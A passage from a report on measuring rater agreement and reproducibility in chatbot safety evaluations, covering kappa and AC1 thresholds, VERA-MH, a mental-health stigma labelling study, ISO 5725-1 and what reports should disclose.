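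The averaged ICCs in the psychiatrist study are similarly uncertain. Six of the eight factors reached 0.40 when Jafari and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores, but only actionability and active listening had intervals entirely above 0.40. The averaged ICC for severity of harm was 0.406, with an interval from 0.254 to 0.529.

Gwet, who proposed AC1, recommends a stricter procedure in *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*. A researcher calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, then chooses the highest grade that the true coefficient reaches with at least 95% probability. In Gwet's simulations of small studies, the usual comparison could grade purely random ratings as "excellent". A coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on the familiar scales, but with ten items, two raters and two categories, it isn't statistically distinguishable from 0.

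By this standard, VERA-MH's 0.77 for clinicians is comfortably above 0.70, since its interval starts at 0.71. The true value has only about a one-in-seven chance of being above 0.80. Both conclusions depend on the published interval, which is probably too narrow for the reasons given in the section on distress.

### Passing without better labels

A pooled coefficient can exceed 0.80 even when raters agree poorly on the most important label. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 conversations into "fine", "unhelpful" and "dangerous". They agree that 560 are fine, 340 are unhelpful and 10 are dangerous. Another 70 are called "fine" by one rater and "unhelpful" by the other, and the remaining 20 are called "unhelpful" by one and "dangerous" by the other. In both groups, each rater gives the more severe label half the time. Kappa is 0.82, but each rater called 20 conversations dangerous and the other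 agreed on only 10 of them.

Pooling across scales can also make agreement look better than it is on most of them. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors, and about three times the 0.087 for boundaries. Bentley and colleagues set their 0.70 threshold only for overall agreement across the five dimensions, so the study could meet its standard even if one dimension fell below 0.70.

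Teams can also clear a threshold without changing the raters or improving their skill. They can balance the test set, which raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.67 in the example above. They can remove disputed conversations, as in the unanimous version of the film dialogues, or report AC1 where kappa is low. Each can be legitimate, but none makes the labels on ordinary conversations more accurate.

In *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted in pairs about distressing news articles, and three people labelled each of 5,821 turns for empathy, emotion, emotional polarity and self-disclosure. Alpha was 0.274 for empathy, 0.335 for self-disclosure, 0.389 for emotion and 0.442 for polarity. The overall alpha was 0.492, higher than any of these four values. Omitaomu and colleagues explain that they calculated the four values within each conversation and then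 averaged them, which gives lower results.

They add that every category would exceed 0.7 if they filtered the ratings by their deviation from the average and changed how they computed alpha. In a footnote they call this common "alpha hacking" and let users of the dataset decide whether to do it. In an extreme case, such filtering can make random labels agree. If three people label conversations by tossing coins, and a team deletes the minority vote whenever they split, the remaining votes will agree perfectly.

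### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Reidsma and Carletta tested whether labels that pass a threshold are good enough for training classifiers. They simulated 3,000 items with correct labels from five categories, then added errors to the labels to imitate human raters. They made 200 versions of the labels with kappas from 0 to 1, trained a neural network on 2,000 items from each, and tested it on the other 1,000. Because they knew the correct labels, they could compare the network's apparent accuracy, measured against the simulated raters' labels, with its real accuracy, measured against the correct ones.

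When the simulated raters made random errors, the network performed better than its test scores suggested, even at low kappas. It learned the real pattern despite the noise, but its correct answers were scored as wrong wherever the rater had mislabeled the test item. When the raters overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its scores overstated its performance because the test labels had the same bias.

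The kappa needed to prevent this inflation depended on how strongly the item's features predicted its correct label. When they predicted it very strongly, apparent accuracy was too high only below a kappa of about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, apparent accuracy could be too high at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, and when it was weak, even above 0.80. So labels with a kappa of 0.50 and random errors can be better training data than labels with a kappa of 0.80 and a consistent bias.

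The mechanism in the simulation plausibly applies to chatbot transcripts. If raters tend to flag any conversation that mentions medication, a classifier can learn to do the same and score well against their labels. The simulation's exact turning points don't apply, because it used only one feature and two simple kinds of error.

Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can guarantee that labels are fit for use. They also cite a survey by Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio, who observed that different ways of calculating agreement give different values, which makes it hard to judge them all by the same threshold.

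Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns by testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's, using only the items on which the two disagree. This doesn't work for yes/no labels, because the two labels on a disputed item are always opposites. A team with such labels can instead check whether one rater does most of the flagging, and whether the disputes cluster around one topic or chatbot.

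Omitaomu and colleagues defend their low alphas by quoting an article by Richard Craggs and Mary McGee Wood, who argue that no scale can suit every labelling scheme because both the things people label and the uses of the labels differ. This is a good reason not to reject the dataset just because its alphas are below 0.667. But if the right standard depends on the use, the team still has to show that the labels are good enough for that use.

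They infer that the data are sufficient for modelling empathy because a language model trained on the dataset predicted the empathy labels with a correlation of 0.771. This doesn't settle the question because, as Reidsma and Carletta's result shows, the model may have learned the raters' habits along with the empathy. The random split of turns adds to the risk, since turns from one conversation could end up in both the training and the test data. The labels also had a correlation of only 0.13 with how empathetic the other person in the chat found the speaker, and no significant correlation with the speaker's own account. Both comparisons involve different views of empathy, so the low values don't prove that the labels are wrong, but they give little support to the claim that the labels are valid.

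This example also illustrates the best argument for fixed thresholds, which is that a team can nearly always find a reason to accept its coefficient if it decides what is acceptable only after seeing the result. Choosing a threshold in advance prevents that, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and gives outsiders a simple way to notice a problem. Critics of routine averaging need a standard too, since Jafari and colleagues recommend averaging scores only on factors with adequate reliability, which requires someone to define "adequate".

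The two sides are easier to reconcile if a team sets its own threshold beforehand, based on how it will use the labels. Suppose it will send every flagged conversation to a crisis counsellor and wants at least four in five flags to be correct. If 2% of conversations are unsafe and raters are as likely to mislabel a safe conversation as an unsafe one, each rater can be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. On a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe conversations, two such raters would have a kappa of about 0.98 if their mistakes were independent, so the conventional 0.80 would be far too lenient.

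Even raters with a kappa of 0.40 on the balanced set could be good enough if the team only wants to know which of two chatbots is safer and the chatbots' true unsafe rates are 20% and 40%. The raters would report rates of about 31% and 44%. Rating 300 conversations per chatbot would usually be enough to detect that gap, as long as the raters were equally error-prone on both chatbots.

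## What can reproducibility standards guarantee, and what can they not?

A rule that results must be "reproducible" guarantees little unless it specifies what someone should be able to repeat. Suppose a company reports that its companion chatbot isolates users in 6% of test conversations, and that its raters had an alpha of 0.82. An outsider who doubts the 6% could redo the arithmetic, ask other people to rate the transcripts, or run the whole test again, and these checks can give different answers.

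### Five ways to repeat a result

| What someone repeats | What success shows | What the team must publish | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation, from stored labels | The score follows from the labels | Every rater's label for every conversation, and the formula or code | Whether the labels mean anything |
| The labelling, with the same raters | Each rater is consistent over time | The rubric, both sets of labels and the gap between them | Whether other people read the rubric the same way |
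| The labelling, with new raters | The written instructions are enough to produce similar labels | Full transcripts, the rubric, training material and how the team recruited raters | Whether the chatbot would behave the same way again |
| The scenarios, with new conversations | The score doesn't depend on one set of transcripts | User profiles, prompts, code, settings and model versions | Whether the score depends on these particular scenarios |
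| The whole test, with new scenarios for the same concept | The score holds beyond the situations the team first chose | The definition of the concept and the rules for writing scenarios | Whether the definition is right, and whether real users behave like the simulated ones |

Recomputing a score takes almost no effort and catches mistakes, but it would succeed even if the raters had chosen labels at random. Outsiders usually can't repeat the labelling with the same raters, so they depend on the original team to run a retest and publish it. An LLM judge is easier to retest, as long as its maker still offers the same version.

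A result can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, the chatbot from the section on repeated runs has a one-in-five chance of failing each scenario. If its developer runs the fifty scenarios ten times and publishes only the best run, the reported unsafe rate will be about 11% instead of 20%. The transcripts are genuine, the calculation is correct, and new raters may agree with every label, so only a rerun would reveal that the developer chose the best run. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk for VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark, because nobody independently verifies the code version and settings behind a reported result.

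A rerun also needs a rule for how close its score must be to the original. Suppose two teams each run the same fifty scenarios once on a chatbot with a 20% unsafe rate, and half of the variance in verdicts comes from differences between runs. Their scores will differ by up to 11 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons, so a rerun that gets 29% does not refute a published 20%. If each team runs every scenario four times, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points.

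### What ISO means by reproducibility

Laboratories that test materials have faced the same problem for much longer. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), or ISO 5725-1, defines their terms. It comes from ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Precision is how closely results agree with each other under stated conditions. Repeatability conditions keep every factor that influences the measurement the same, while reproducibility conditions let some or all of those factors vary. The standard treats these as the extremes of least and most variation, and allows for intermediate conditions.

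Krippendorff's "reproducibility" is narrower, since it covers only different raters applying the same rubric. A team that asks new raters to read old transcripts can call its labels reproducible in his sense without testing any new conversations. The term is therefore informative only if the team also lists what changed between the two rounds of rating.

ISO's basic model divides a test result into three parts:

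$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $m$ is the general mean for the item, $B$ is how far one laboratory's results tend to lie from that mean, and $e$ is the random error in a single measurement. If $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of $B$ across laboratories and $\sigma_r$ is that of $e$, results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

In a hypothetical example where the laboratories are teams of raters, each team labels the same 1,000 transcripts and reports the percentage it rates unsafe. When a team repeats its own labelling, its results have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The teams' typical results have a standard deviation of 6 points. Then 95% of the time, two results from the same team will be within about 5.5 points of each other, and two results from different teams will be within about 17.5 points. A company that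 has only repeated its own labelling would greatly underestimate how far an outside team's result might be from its own.

The ISO document only partly fits safety labels. It covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, although that value may be calculated from many observations. A verdict of "manipulative" on one conversation is therefore outside its scope, while an unsafe rate is a closer match. The document also assumes that everyone measures an identical item in exactly the same way. A stored transcript is the same item for every rater, but a rerun is the same item only if the "item" is the chatbot rather than the conversation.

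ISO distinguishes precision from trueness, which is how close the average of many results is to the true value. In practice, laboratories replace the true value with an accepted reference value. This can be based on scientific principles, assigned by a national or international organisation, or set by consensus from collaborative experiments. If none of these exists, ISO allows the mean of a specified population of measurements.

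For labels such as "manipulative" or "empathetic", the only available reference may often be the last option, the average verdict of some population of raters. A panel could then have perfect trueness while sharing that population's misconceptions.

The standard is voluntary, although a contract or regulator could require a company to follow it. It lists gases, liquids, powders and solid objects as possible test items, but not human labels. Its stated purposes are to define precision and trueness and explain how to estimate them, not to set a minimum that every method must reach. A team could therefore apply it correctly and still find that its labels are very unreliable. Bentley and colleagues write that there is no universal standard for deciding whether a chatbot is safe.

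### A new rater with a lower bar

Careful instructions don't ensure that a labelling method will work as well with new raters. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked psychology researchers whether news articles and Reddit posts stigmatised people with conditions such as schizophrenia and ADHD. Three raters labelled 120 texts in the second round. For the third round, a PhD student replaced a professor, and the new trio labelled 150 other texts.

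| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters gave the same label | 61.7% | 39.3% |
| AC1, all three raters | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| AC1, the two raters who took part in both rounds | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The newcomer marked 66.7% of the texts as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Baes and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to the newcomer. The third round also introduced new texts and a more explicit decision rule, which could have affected agreement. But the two returning raters used the same new texts and rule as the newcomer, and their agreement with each other barely changed.

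The published figures are detailed enough to work out how each pair's labels overlapped in the third round:

| Pair | Both marked stigma | Only one marked stigma | Neither did | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two returning raters | 18 | 46 | 86 | 0.23 |
| First returning rater and newcomer | 38 | 69 | 43 | 0.19 |
| Second returning rater and newcomer | 35 | 67 | 48 | 0.24 |

The newcomer marked as stigmatising 38 of the 45 texts that one colleague had marked and 35 of the 37 that the other had. Most of the disagreement came from dozens of other texts that only the newcomer marked. The newcomer seems to have understood the task but applied a lower threshold for stigma.

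The returning raters agreed on only 18 stigmatising texts, and their kappa with each other was about as low as their kappas with the newcomer. The same reconstruction for the second round gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.21 for the original trio, compared with 0.16 for the new trio. Most of the fall in AC1 therefore comes from the newcomer's high flag rate, because AC1 tends to be higher when a label is rare and the newcomer's flags made this label more common. The original trio already agreed poorly about which texts were stigmatising, even though its AC1 was 0.62.

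On these 150 texts, the reported rate of stigma could have been 25%, 30% or 67%, depending on who did the labelling. Baes and colleagues settled the disputes by discussion, revised their guidelines and published the codebook. The final labels may still depend on understandings that the raters reached in conversation and never wrote down. A team could test this by giving the finished codebook to people who took no part in those discussions. The texts were short extracts and posts, so the gap between raters may be larger or smaller for chatbot transcripts.

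### Benchmarks that change after validation

The clinicians' alpha of 0.77 for VERA-MH describes a version of the benchmark that its developers have since revised.

| | Version the clinicians rated | Version described in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User profiles | 10 | 100 |
| Limit on each conversation | 20 turns or 4,000 words | 30 turns |
| Questions for each conversation | A form with 30 items | A flow of up to 35 questions, where each answer determines the next |

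Bentley and colleagues also report changing the simulated users after the study. The clinicians had found them repetitive, so the developers made the simulated users remember their own earlier statements. The paper states that its results apply to the original simulation and that later versions need new validation.

Belli and colleagues nevertheless cite the 0.77 as a reason to trust automated judging in the revised benchmark. It provides some support, because the five dimensions and the four possible ratings are the same. But the new version gives raters longer conversations with a wider range of users, so agreement could rise or fall. Having clinicians from another employer rate a sample of the new conversations would test both the revision and the rubric's dependence on Spring Health staff.

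Freezing a benchmark would keep its scores comparable, but it would also preserve known faults such as the repetitive users. When ISO replaced the 1994 edition of ISO 5725-1 in 2023, it listed in the foreword the definitions the committee had removed and added. Benchmark developers can likewise revise a benchmark and list the changes, provided every published score includes the benchmark version.

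OpenAI similarly warns that its future figures on distressed users may not be directly comparable with past ones, because it keeps refining its taxonomies, the guides that define sensitive conversations and good responses to them. Such changes matter most for rare events. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If a revised taxonomy also included some indirect remarks and added another 0.05% of users, the estimate would rise by a third even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

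The remedy is to label one sample of conversations under both the old and the new taxonomy. If 30% more conversations are flagged under the new one, readers know roughly how much of a later increase to discount. OpenAI's warning is honest, but without this comparison outsiders can't tell whether a change in the results comes from users or from the new definitions.

### Limits that no standard removes

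Many AI models are hosted, so users reach them over the internet and can't keep a copy of the version tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On challenging mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated scoring rated the August version 27% compliant with the company's desired behaviour and the October version 92%. Someone who tested the default model in September and again in late October could correctly have reached opposite conclusions.

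The simulated user and the judge are often hosted models too. Belli and colleagues warn that even a version number or release date may not be enough, because a company can change the processing around a model. They suggest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. That would keep the simulated user and the judge stable, but not a closed chatbot under test. Stored transcripts are the best record of what a discontinued version did, since new raters can read them when nobody can rerun the scenarios.

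Researchers who use real conversations must also protect the privacy of the people in them. Baes and colleagues released only the publicly available part of their benchmark and paraphrased the Reddit examples. Paraphrasing protects the writer but can remove the evidence for a label. If a report summarised the chatbot's suggestion to Ruth as "it proposed a quiet night in", a new rater would not see that the chatbot had compared itself favourably with her friends.

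A company that can't release transcripts can publish the labels without the text, which lets outsiders recompute the score. It can also invite independent raters to read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement. This tests much more, but everyone else has to trust those raters and the company's selection of conversations.

Simulated conversations avoid the privacy problem, but their results can be perfectly repeatable and still not apply to real users. Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time and sometimes put their state of mind between asterisks. A phrase like "\*feels hopeless\*" makes risk easier for a chatbot to detect, but few real users would write that way. Every rerun with the same simulator would make detection easier in the same way, and new scenarios might too.

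Belli and colleagues removed those habits, but they point out that nobody has settled what realistic conversations should look like. Therapy transcripts are a poor model because people tend to be more direct with chatbots. Bentley and colleagues write that they don't yet know whether results from synthetic conversations apply to real interactions and outcomes. VERA-MH tests only a model's text, so it leaves out pop-ups, timers and any human help in the finished product.

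A wrong definition can also produce reproducible labels if it is easy to apply. Suppose a team defines "isolating" as any reply in which the chatbot mentions that it is always available. Labels based on this definition could be reproduced under all five kinds of repetition. Yet raters would flag a chatbot that tells Ruth she can write at any hour and should also ring her sister, and they would miss one that talks her out of every visit without mentioning its availability.

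### Is a flawed test worth repeating?

Defenders of reproducibility standards can accept these limits and still argue that if others can repeat a flawed test, they can find the flaw and correct it. Several criticisms earlier in this report were possible only because researchers had published enough detail. Readers can see that a 5 for severity meant "no foreseeable harm" in the psychiatrists' study because Jafari and colleagues published their rubric. They can work out how the stigma raters' labels overlapped because Baes and colleagues reported each pair separately. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can determine how far its clinicians' 71–77% agreement exceeded chance.

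The reply supports publishing the material more strongly than it supports trusting the score. Correction depends on someone doing the work, and the cheapest checks are not always the most useful. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one provider's model with VERA-MH costs around $220, so other researchers can easily rerun it. Recruiting and training a new group of clinicians costs far more. Researchers may therefore rerun a benchmark successfully many times while its labels still rest on the judgement of six people from one company.

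Publishing a test also lets developers optimise their chatbots for it. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, which makes memorising answers harder, but its 100 user profiles are fixed and public. A developer could tune a chatbot to do well with those profiles without making it safer for other users. Outsiders can check for this by testing the chatbot with profiles the developer hasn't seen.

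### What a report should disclose

VERA-MH is a useful example of disclosure. Its developers have published the code, the simulated users' prompts, the raw conversations, the clinicians' ratings and tagged versions of the rubric. Studies should also report technical settings. Belli and colleagues had to raise the output limit for GPT-5 models to 5,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) because the models used up the default limit on internal reasoning and returned no results.

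A report whose labels others can check should include:

- the definition of each label, the exact version of the rubric and the training material
- who the raters were, how the team recruited them and whether they work for the developer
- every rater's original label, before any discussion or majority vote, under an anonymous code
- agreement and retest figures for each label separately, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals
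- the transcripts, or an account of what the team withheld or altered and how independent raters can gain access
- how the team selected the conversations, and how many runs it carried out, including any it discarded
- the scenarios and prompts, the versions and settings of the tested model, simulated user and judge, and the dates of the runs
- every change since the last validation, with results from a sample labelled under both versions
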